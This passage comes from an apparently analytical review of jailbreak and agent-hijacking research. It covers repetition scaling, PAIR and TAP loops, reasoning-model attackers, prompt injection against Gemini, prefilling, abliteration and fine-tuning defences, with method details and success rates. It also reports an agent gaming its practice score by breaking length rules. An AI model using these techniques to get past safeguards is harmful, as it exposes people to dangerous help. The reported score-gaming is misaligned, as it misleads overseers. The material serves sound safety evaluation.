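The first factor is the power law, and the second is an exponential decline that takes over at large *N*. In their explanation, the safest requests in the set determine which decline occurs. If some requests have a *p* arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the added text is strong enough to give every request a minimum chance of success, the share of requests that still fail falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, for example, fewer than one request in 20,000 would fail all 1,000 attempts. They saw the faster decline on the small Llama-3.2-3B but not on a stronger GPT model.

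In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle stays in a trap until random motion carries it over a barrier. Each harmful request has its own barrier, and each random change to the wording adds another of random height. The chance of a harmful answer shrinks exponentially with the total height. The average heights across requests roughly follow a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies.

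This model predicts that the failure rate falls faster than any power law, with an exponent that keeps growing as *N* increases instead of staying constant. When Biroli measured the exponent for a small Qwen model, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Biroli attributes the crossover in these measurements to the limited number of test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attacker is likely to have succeeded on all the others, nearly all the remaining failures come from that one. The failure rate for a single request is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is exponential. The mixture in the table above behaves the same way, and after a few hundred attempts its failure rate is almost exactly half of 0.9995^*N*. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 test requests, the failure rate for larger subsets followed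 the predicted curve for longer before departing from it.

This explanation probably accounts for at least some of the reported crossovers, since every finite test must produce one eventually. It could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the change mainly with stronger attacks on weaker models, because a stronger attack makes the hardest request easier and the crossover happen sooner. But Biroli tested different attacks. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. A smaller check with altered characters gave similar results. So strong attacks may still create a minimum chance of success.

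Biroli's forecasts were more accurate than those of Feng and colleagues at very large *N*. Biroli fitted both methods to at most 100 random changes per request and predicted failure rates for up to 10,000. The typical error of Biroli's forecasts was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta method on the two models tested. One automated judge was very lenient, and people agreed with only 14% of the successes it flagged on one model, but Biroli's forecasts were still more accurate under a stricter judge.

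On the smaller of those models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The dispute therefore matters little in practice for a low-effort attacker who sends perhaps 50 or 100 messages, and a tester can make that many attempts and count the successes. It becomes important when a developer wants to know what someone with a large computing budget could do.

### When a hundred attempts are really one

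All these formulas assume that the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred of theirs were in effect copies of one attempt. They were testing an attack that disguises a harmful request as a programming exercise, always in exactly the same way, and their software ran the target model at temperature 0. Each of the hundred answers was genuine, but the only variation came from small numerical differences in the computation, which changed some answers slightly. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

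As a check, they recommend dividing the number of different answers to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over all requests. This takes one line of code. In their corrected experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1. A low value may indicate a mistake, but it can also occur when a filter blocks every attempt and returns the same standard refusal each time.

Once the attempts really differ, a tester can work out the success rate for smaller budgets without running new tests. Suppose the tester has made *M* attempts at a request and *k* of them succeeded. An attacker with only *N* attempts is like someone drawing *N* answers at random from those *M*. The chance of drawing at least one success is exactly

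1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only failures. With two successes in 100 attempts, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 19.1% chance of getting at least one of them. Averaging this over all the requests gives the attack success rate at *N*. The method can't go beyond the *M* attempts already made, so larger budgets need a forecast.

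The same data also give the expected number of attempts to the first success. If the *M* answers come in random order, the first success appears on average at position (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1). For two successes in 100, that is 101/3, or about the 34th attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the median over requests with at least one success. This median can be low even if the attack fails on most requests, so readers also need the success rate.

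Whether repetition gets past a safeguard also depends on where the safeguard makes its decision. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, with SAGE, and with Llama Guard 3. SAGE prompts the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it in the same reply. Llama Guard 3 is a separate filter that checks the request first. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

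| What the attacker sends | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plain request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new paraphrase each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| The same programming exercise | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A reworded programming exercise each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With no defence, plain repetition succeeded on about half the requests, and random character changes raised this to 89%. Hughes and colleagues also found that the changes help. But neither method did well against SAGE, and plain repetition also did badly against the filter.

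The filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending a blocked request achieves nothing. An attacker has to change the text, and paraphrasing worked much better than scrambling letters against this filter. Scrambling got through more often against a different filter, so the number of distinct messages alone doesn't show how thoroughly a test has probed a filter.

With SAGE, the safety judgement is part of the model's randomly sampled reply, so each attempt gets a new judgement. The disguised exercise, repeated with the same wording, succeeded on 67 requests. In a separate run of this attack, lowering the temperature to 0 cut the number of successful requests from 59 to 16, while the number for the undefended model fell only from 96 to 83. The researchers conclude that developers should separate the safety check from the answer and ensure that repeating a request doesn't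 change the verdict.

Repetition also makes the usual measure of a defence, the share of individual attempts it blocks, misleading. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of the individual attempts with the disguised exercise, yet 12 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once. The results also depend on how severe an answer must be to count as a success. When the researchers counted only answers with specific, usable details, the 67 successes on Llama fell to 24. All their targets were open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so these figures can't be applied directly to the largest companies' products.

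### Long conversations and extra attempts

Some attacks spread a request over a conversation. The attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one, so that no single message looks alarming. Each conversation contains many messages, and the software that runs it often retries after a refusal or starts again with a new plan. Part of the attack's success could therefore come from having more attempts.

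In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much five such attacks depend on their budgets. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 messages. Then they limited all five to ten messages, with at most three retries at each step and no restarts. On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut the success rate of Chain of Attack from 81% to 46%, and that of X-Teaming, which plans several strategies in advance, from 57% to 32%. Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy and writes each message in response to the last answer, stayed at about 24%.

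Requiring three judges to agree changed the results again. With the smaller budget, Crescendo was the best attack on three of the four models, with 67% on GPT-4o. The exception was GPT-5, where X-Teaming got 25% and Crescendo 18%. Running Crescendo's single strategy several times also eventually did about as well as working through X-Teaming's list of different strategies. Random variation between runs seems to have provided much of the variety that the list was supposed to add.

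These experiments compare conversations with other conversations, so they don't directly show whether a conversation works better than sending one message repeatedly. We can make a rough comparison for GPT-4o, because Hughes and colleagues also used 159 HarmBench requests. They had a 50% success rate with 100 altered copies of each request, while Crescendo had 67% with at most ten messages. The two studies used different judges and perhaps different versions of the model, but the gap still suggests that a well-run conversation adds something that repetition doesn't, at least on that model. It also takes more effort, because a person or program has to read each answer and write the next message.

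### Repeated attempts to hijack agents

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed against AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as reading email or booking travel. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping that the agent follows them instead of the user's. In early 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of such attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated each attack.

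The increase is smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every hijacking task had a 57% chance of success, two independent attempts would raise that to about 82%, and a few more would bring it close to 100%. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, as with the harmful requests. Attackers may also find repetition easier here than in a chat window, because they can send the same email to many people who use the same agent, without needing an account with the company that runs it.

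CAISI later helped analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. The competition didn't test plain repetition, because participants were inventing new attacks, but the same arithmetic applies. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000. A model that stopped each attempt with a probability of 99.99% would still have had about an 85% chance of failing at least once.

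## Using one language model to attack another

Rewording a request by hand for every attempt is slow, but a second language model can do it in seconds. In the simplest version, this attacker model rewrites the harmful request once, without receiving the target's reply. In the more involved version, a program sends each reply to the attacker model and prompts it for a better attempt.

### A single rewrite and a loop

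To rewrite a harmful request once, a person needs an attacker model that will help and a short instruction, such as to turn the request into fiction. The person then pastes the result into the target model's chat window and reads the answer. Asking the attacker model for fifty versions instead of one takes no extra skill.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced an early and widely copied version of the loop, called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It has four steps:

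1. The attacker model reads an instruction that states the goal, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The program sends the candidate to the target in a fresh conversation.
3. A judge model marks the reply as a jailbreak or a failure.
4. After a failure, the program gives the attacker model the candidate, the reply and the mark, and the attacker model writes an improved candidate.

This attack also requires a person to supply the program, the judge, and automated access to both models. Writing the instruction takes some thought too. Chao and colleagues wrote three, based on role-playing, logical argument and appeals to authority, and included examples of good attacks. When they removed the examples, the success rate against the open-weight model Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Anyone can now copy the published instructions.

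PAIR sent up to 90 queries per request, in 30 separate runs of three steps each. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, at about three cents per success. Its success rate was 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2, and 0% against Claude 2. All of these target models are now several generations old.

PAIR's feedback may have mattered less than its design suggests. Most of the jailbreaks came on the first or second query of a run, and in runs of more than 50 steps the attacker model tended to get stuck repeating itself. This is partly because a run stops when it succeeds, which leaves the harder cases for later steps. But PAIR's 30 runs also begin with 30 rewrites made without any feedback, and those probably account for a good part of its success.

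### A hundred candidates from a small model

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) left out the feedback in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*. Their attack, LIAR, uses GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and no safety training. GPT-2 continues the text of the harmful request for up to 30 tokens. LIAR generates many continuations, sends the request with each one attached, and keeps the best result.

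The table compares LIAR with other attacks that add a suffix to the request. GCG uses the target's gradients to search for the suffix, AutoDAN uses genetic search, and AdvPrompter trains a language model to write suffixes. The results are averages over six target models, most of them small and old.

| Attack | Preparation | Time per suffix | Success with 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
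| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| AutoDAN | 1 minute | 14 minutes | 81% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.13 seconds | 46% | 73% | 87% |
| LIAR | 37 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 33% | 60% | 79% |

One GCG suffix works much better than one LIAR suffix, but it takes far longer to make. GCG would need about 26 hours to write one suffix for each of the 104 test requests, while LIAR would need about 14 minutes to write a hundred for each. Collecting the target's replies to LIAR's 10,400 suffixes would add roughly half an hour if the target is a small model. Beetham and colleagues consider LIAR better suited to testing than to real attacks because it needs so many queries to the target.

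They also give a mathematical argument for why the method works. Under certain assumptions, the gap between LIAR and an ideal attacker is at most

KL / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of candidates and KL measures how much the ideal attacker's suffixes differ from what GPT-2 would normally write. Doubling the number of candidates roughly halves this limit. The researchers warn that the guarantee may not hold in practice.

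The scoring is a bigger concern. A reply counted as a success if none of the listed refusal phrases appeared in its first 30 or so tokens. GPT-2's continuation can also change the request's meaning, so the target may be answering a different, harmless question. This kind of scoring can greatly inflate a success rate, as in Nguyen and colleagues' translation test. The 79% is therefore probably too high, though the same problem affects the other attacks' scores to some extent.

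On newer targets, LIAR with 100 attempts scored 96% against Llama 3.3 70B, 59% against GPT-4.1-mini and 37% against GPT-4.1. AdvPrompter, trained only against Vicuna, reached 62% against GPT-4.1, so training the attacker model did help against that target.

### Reasoning models as attackers

A more capable attacker model can plan a whole conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In each conversation, the attacker received a page of instructions and a harmful request, then had ten turns to get a target model to help with the request. Pairing each attacker with each of nine targets on 70 requests produced 2,520 conversations. No person intervened once a conversation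 had started.

Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm. The researchers counted only replies with the maximum score as successes, and they reserved that score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests.

That figure is easy to misread. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers got a maximum-score reply from any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. The share of individual replies with the maximum score was between 2.3% and 7.9%, depending on the subject. The results for each target are more useful, although they still combine all four attackers:

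| Target model | Requests with a maximum-score reply |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

In 2025, this attack would have succeeded on nearly every request against one company's model and almost none against another's. Success rates varied just as much between attacking models. Across all targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 on 13%. Qwen3's messages often revealed its planned tactics to the target. It also confused its role and worked against the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

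When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a maximum-score reply to more than about 4% of them. The conversations clearly got more help than a plain request. But the direct test seems to have used one message per request, while the main experiment used four conversations of ten messages with each target, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do by sending the plain request 40 times.

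Hagendorff and colleagues say their method "demands no technical expertise". This is fair for someone who copies their instructions, at least if a program passes the messages between the models. But the instructions are fairly detailed, with eight persuasion tactics, directions to start with harmless questions and escalate, and guidance on responding to a refusal. The researchers refined them through "extensive pretesting". The attacking models mostly used the listed tactics, such as flattery (in 85% of cases) and claims of an educational purpose (69%), and added little of their own. So the experiment is good evidence that models can carry out a persuasion strategy without supervision, but weaker evidence that they can come up with one.

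### Hidden instructions against Gemini

Attacker models can also write the hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against such attacks. In the main example, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains planted text. The attack succeeds if Gemini then sends the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The planted text has to work in conversations the attacker has never seen.

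They compared three automated attacks:

- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** has an attacker model write several versions of the planted text, then keeps and develops the ones that bring Gemini's output closest to the desired command. It needs only the output.
- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to write the text and another to suggest improvements. It also needs the probability that Gemini will issue the command.
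- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to the text and keeps those that raise this probability.

TAP is the easiest of these for an outsider to run because it doesn't need the model's probabilities, which commercial services often don't reveal. The table shows how often each attack's best text stole a passport number, with the number of queries it took to find that text in brackets. Gemini 2.0 had no defences against these attacks, while Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist them.

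| Test | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% (2,700) | 66.2% (540) | 74.8% (12,519) |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% (2,160) | 40.8% (1,560) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% (4,320) | 96.8% (16,740) | 98.6% (125,188) |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% (2,160) | 59.6% (12,480) | 0% |

TAP had the highest success rate in every row, despite having the least information, and it always used far fewer queries than Beam Search. A highly effective attack text against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce. Training Gemini to resist the attacks nearly eliminated the success of Beam Search's strings of random tokens but was much less effective against TAP's ordinary sentences. The difference was especially large in the calendar test, which used a tool that Google had left out of the training data.

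The researchers also reused texts that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. If they had stopped there, they would have greatly overestimated the safety of Gemini 2.5, because about 2,000 new queries with TAP raised the success rate to 94.6% in the calendar test. An adaptive attack can therefore take little effort, and a low-effort baseline that allows only recycled attacks may miss it.

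Recycled attacks were still worth running. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with each of the three attacks. In eight of the 24 combinations, recycled attacks did better than attacks developed against the defended model. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search misleading signals without making the model safer, much like the hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers.

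One of the most effective defences was a simple warning, placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test, and combining it with Gemini 2.5's training lowered the rate to 6.2%. But a warning like this might also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. All these tests used the model without the other protections in Google's products, so they probably overstate how often the attacks would work on real users.

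### When the attacker model refuses

A well-behaved model may refuse to write attacks. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate attack that plans conversations and keeps a library of tactics. When Llama 3.3 70B was the attacker, it produced usable attacks for only 16, 21 and 17 of 100 harmful goals against three targets. It refused or broke off the rest, even though the instructions described the work as a safety test. The attacks it did produce were usually weak. Of the models tried, only the Qwen-3 family cooperated consistently.

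A low success rate can mean that the attacker model refused to write attacks, not that the target was safe. If the attacker model produces usable attacks for only 16% of the goals, the measured success rate can't exceed 16%, however weak the target is. Testers should report how often the attacker model produced a usable attack, or at least check.

Refusals also depend on the instructions and on how far the conversation has gone. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, but it often objected and withdrew after the target had already started to give harmful help, which was the behavior being tested for.

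A determined person can avoid the problem by choosing a model with little safety training. Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, and Beetham and colleagues used GPT-2. A determined person can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this to 22 models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. That takes some technical skill, so a tester who wants to represent a low-effort attacker should probably start with a model that already cooperates.

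### The gap in ability

Removing the refusals let Panfilov and colleagues study how the attacker model's ability affects its success. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks with up to 25 attempts each. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

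To describe this, they converted each percentage *x* to its log-odds, logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. For an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*, their typical curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79

If both models score 60%, the difference is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 80% against a target that scores 60% should succeed on about 71% of requests. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the predicted rate is 8%. A new target could therefore look safe only because the attacker model is outdated, so any fixed specification of an attacker would need regular updates.

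The curve doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Exam scores are also only a rough measure of persuasive skill, though scores on social-science questions predicted success somewhat better than scores on science and engineering questions. Small models can also learn to specialize in attacks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

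A good program can also partly make up for a weaker attacker model. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen-3 attackers with at most 32 billion parameters and succeeded on 61% of one set of goals against GPT-5.5 with an added safety prompt. Their smallest attacker, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average success rate of 65% across targets, compared with 76% for one with 8 billion. Some of these goals were fairly mild, such as writing a defamatory article, so the results may not carry over to requests about weapons.

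Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as models overtake them. That hasn't clearly happened yet, given how quickly the UK AI Security Institute's team broke GPT-5.5. Specialists can also invent methods that the four attacks in the study don't include.

The judge inside the loop mattered less than the attacker. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one hardly changed the success rate over 25 attempts, because the judge had little effect on the quality of the attacks. The judge mainly helped to pick out the best attack, which a person can do by reading all 25 replies, without paying for a strong judge.

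### AI agents that invent attacks

So far the attacker model has written the attack text itself. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write the search algorithms used to find attack text. Specialist researchers ordinarily write these algorithms, which produce some of the most elaborate attacks in the field.

Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding assistant Claude Code. The researchers gave it 33 published attack algorithms, their results, and a script for testing new ones with a fixed amount of computing. For about a hundred rounds, the agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm and tested it on a GPU.

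In one experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters messages by classifying them as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, its best algorithm got the filter to classify 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. This was not a single lucky find, since two independent runs reached 75% and 80% with quite different algorithms.

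In another experiment, the agent practised on three small models by forcing them to produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms to hijack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions. The best of these algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning.

The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only one published algorithm instead of the full library, its best result was much worse, even with internet access. The agents also still need supervision. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 cheated, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, which improved its practice score but didn't help on new requests. In another experiment, the researchers had to stop an agent from copying a competing agent's work.

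Even so, most of the human work was setting up the library and the test script, and the researchers have released their code and the attacks. Each attack on the filter used only 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 17 minutes on a GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A complicated attack can therefore require little effort from the person who runs it, so a tester can't identify a low-effort attacker by the attack's complexity.

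*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least have to withstand attacks developed in this way. This is a reasonable demand for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can compute the gradients that the attack algorithms use. But customers of a closed commercial model can't see its gradients. The company could run the test internally, but the result wouldn't represent what a low-effort outsider could do.

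## Cheap attacks on open-weight models

A customer of a hosted model can only send messages and read the replies. The company controls everything else, including the filters, account bans and later repairs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the whole system and can leave out the filters, which are separate from the model. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mainly on training the model itself to refuse, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*.

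Unlike most chatbot users, someone who has downloaded a model can also write part of its answer and alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They can send the same request ten thousand times without being banned. If someone finds a weakness after the release, the developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

### Writing the start of the answer

In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues from there. This works because a language model chooses each token on the basis of all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Normally the model draws its first token from the distribution

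P(*y*₁ | *x*)

where *x* is the request. After a harmful request, safety training puts most of this probability on words that begin a refusal. If the attacker supplies the first *k* tokens, the first token that the model chooses comes from

P(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ)

and after an opening that already agrees to help, a refusal is much less likely. On a local copy this takes very little code, and several commercial services also offer prefilling as a feature.

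Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI report that it complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A tester who sent only direct requests would have thought the model very safe. When the researchers began each of its answers with the same short piece of text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the method worked in every threat domain they tested.

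Testers who ask only plain questions can also miss help that a model gives while carrying out a longer task. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

FAR.AI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that it refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks. The system message in the table contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts.

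| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | Both of these and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The attack that took the least time did as well as the others. It was a jailbreak template that someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on DeepSeek's new model without changes. DeepSeek had apparently not trained the new model to resist it, though other companies have probably trained their models to resist the most famous old templates. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

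The times come from professionals. A novice would probably need more than 150 minutes to write a good opening, but could paste in the public jailbreak as quickly as anyone else.

The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own service, so none required a downloaded copy of the model. DeepSeek could add a filter to that service at any time, but the public jailbreak would still work on the copies that people have downloaded.

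Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine had already tested prefilling much more widely. They tried 23 styles of opening on 50 open-weight models, using 179 clearly harmful requests and five versions of each opening per request. An answer counted only if two automated judges both rated it strongly helpful. They also sent each request 115 times (23 × 5) without an opening, so that attackers with and without prefilling had the same number of attempts.

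On DeepSeek-R1, plain requests repeated that many times got harmful help 83% of the time, so prefilling could add little. Repetition worked much less well on other models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, but prefilling worked on them. With all 23 styles available, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every large recent model, and the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still helped with 75% of the requests. Some reasoning models wrote out the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in their final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which seems right for a downloaded model, since its user can read the reasoning.

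### Removing the refusal signal

The other low-effort attack, abliteration, changes the model itself. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. In models trained to refuse harmful requests, those requests shift the numbers in a fairly consistent direction, and that shift seems to trigger the refusal. Abliteration edits the model to remove this direction, which requires no further training. The edited model can still interpret the request and keeps the knowledge it had before, but it mostly lacks the signal that would have made it refuse.

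Abliterating a model takes some technical skill, but downloading an already abliterated one takes almost none. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine used a public abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 to write most of their openings.

With five attempts per request, abliterated versions of GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful help on 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of requests, respectively. Prefilling with all 23 styles had about the same success rates on these models.

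The answers differed in quality, though. The researchers had GPT-5.2 compare the best answers from each attack for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better 86.9% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, and the abliterated ones better 85.8% and 92.2% of the time on the two Qwen models. So an attacker who cares about detail would have to choose the method to suit the model.

Abliteration and prefilling can both make a model less capable. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine warn that abliterated models may lose some general ability. In one of their prefilling experiments, openings that skipped GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage cut its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, while an opening written for that model cut it by only 4.8 points. Many harmful requests depend more on facts than on reasoning, so even the larger losses might not matter much to an attacker.

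### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

People can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on harmful examples, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attacker models. Several research groups have built safeguards meant to withstand this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether an attacker could bypass these safeguards with prefilling or abliteration instead of fine-tuning.

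They focused on two defenses, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and SEAM. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning while the developer trains the model, and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM sets up the model so that fine-tuning it to be better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at everything else.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, using a collection of requests called BeaverTails.

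| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings of abliteration on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, abliteration defeated SEAM and did some damage to TAR. With a single setting picked at random, it succeeded on 4% of requests against SEAM and 5% against TAR, about the same as no attack. Prefilling had almost no effect on either.

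An attacker can do much better by first trying the settings on practice requests. Against SEAM, one setting chosen this way succeeded on 58% of requests, and ten settings reached 70%, nearly the full result. SEAM therefore fails against a low-effort attack if the attacker practises first.

Against TAR, one chosen abliteration setting reached only 6% on BeaverTails, and ten reached 15%. Much of the rise from 5% to 26% may therefore come from making 96 attempts, and a fair comparison would give the plain request 96 attempts too. But on AdvBench, another set of requests, one chosen setting raised the success rate against TAR from 4% to 30%, so abliteration has some effect of its own.

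TAR's resistance is hard to judge because its results vary so much within the paper. The paper reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same 96-setting search on a third set of requests, HarmBench. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, rather than 26%. TAR also made the model much less capable. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. Abliteration lowered the ordinary model's score by only one point.

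The separate experiment also tested fine-tuning, the attack that these safeguards were built to stop. Fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of requests against the ordinary model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR. Abliteration succeeded on 99%, 98% and 83% respectively. Three other safeguards, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, were also vulnerable to abliteration. If the abliteration figures again count the best of many settings, the comparison somewhat overstates abliteration's advantage. But a developer who tested SEAM or TAR only against fine-tuning would have missed an easier attack.

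Kuo and colleagues responded with their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. ART alone cut the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. With ART and TAR combined, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. ART also made a small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. The researchers describe it as a first step.

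### Why prefilling failed on Llama and worked on Kimi

Prefilling raised the success rate from 13% to 20% on the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The wording of the opening probably explains most of the difference between the two results. Reusing the same text can't explain it, because both tests used a fixed opening.

Kuo and colleagues used a generic, agreeable phrase that could begin an answer to almost any question. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine had already tested this kind of opening on six large models, and it succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average. Mentioning the subject of the request raised the average to 47.1%, and the best of the 23 styles they tested reached 73.7%.

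Openings written for a specific model worked even better than the general styles. GPT-OSS-120B was fairly resistant to prefilling in its reasoning stage, where all the general styles together succeeded on only 25% of requests. An opening that imitated how the model usually starts to assess a borderline request succeeded on 92.2%, and its wording took little work. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general style. The prefill that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also a mock safety assessment.

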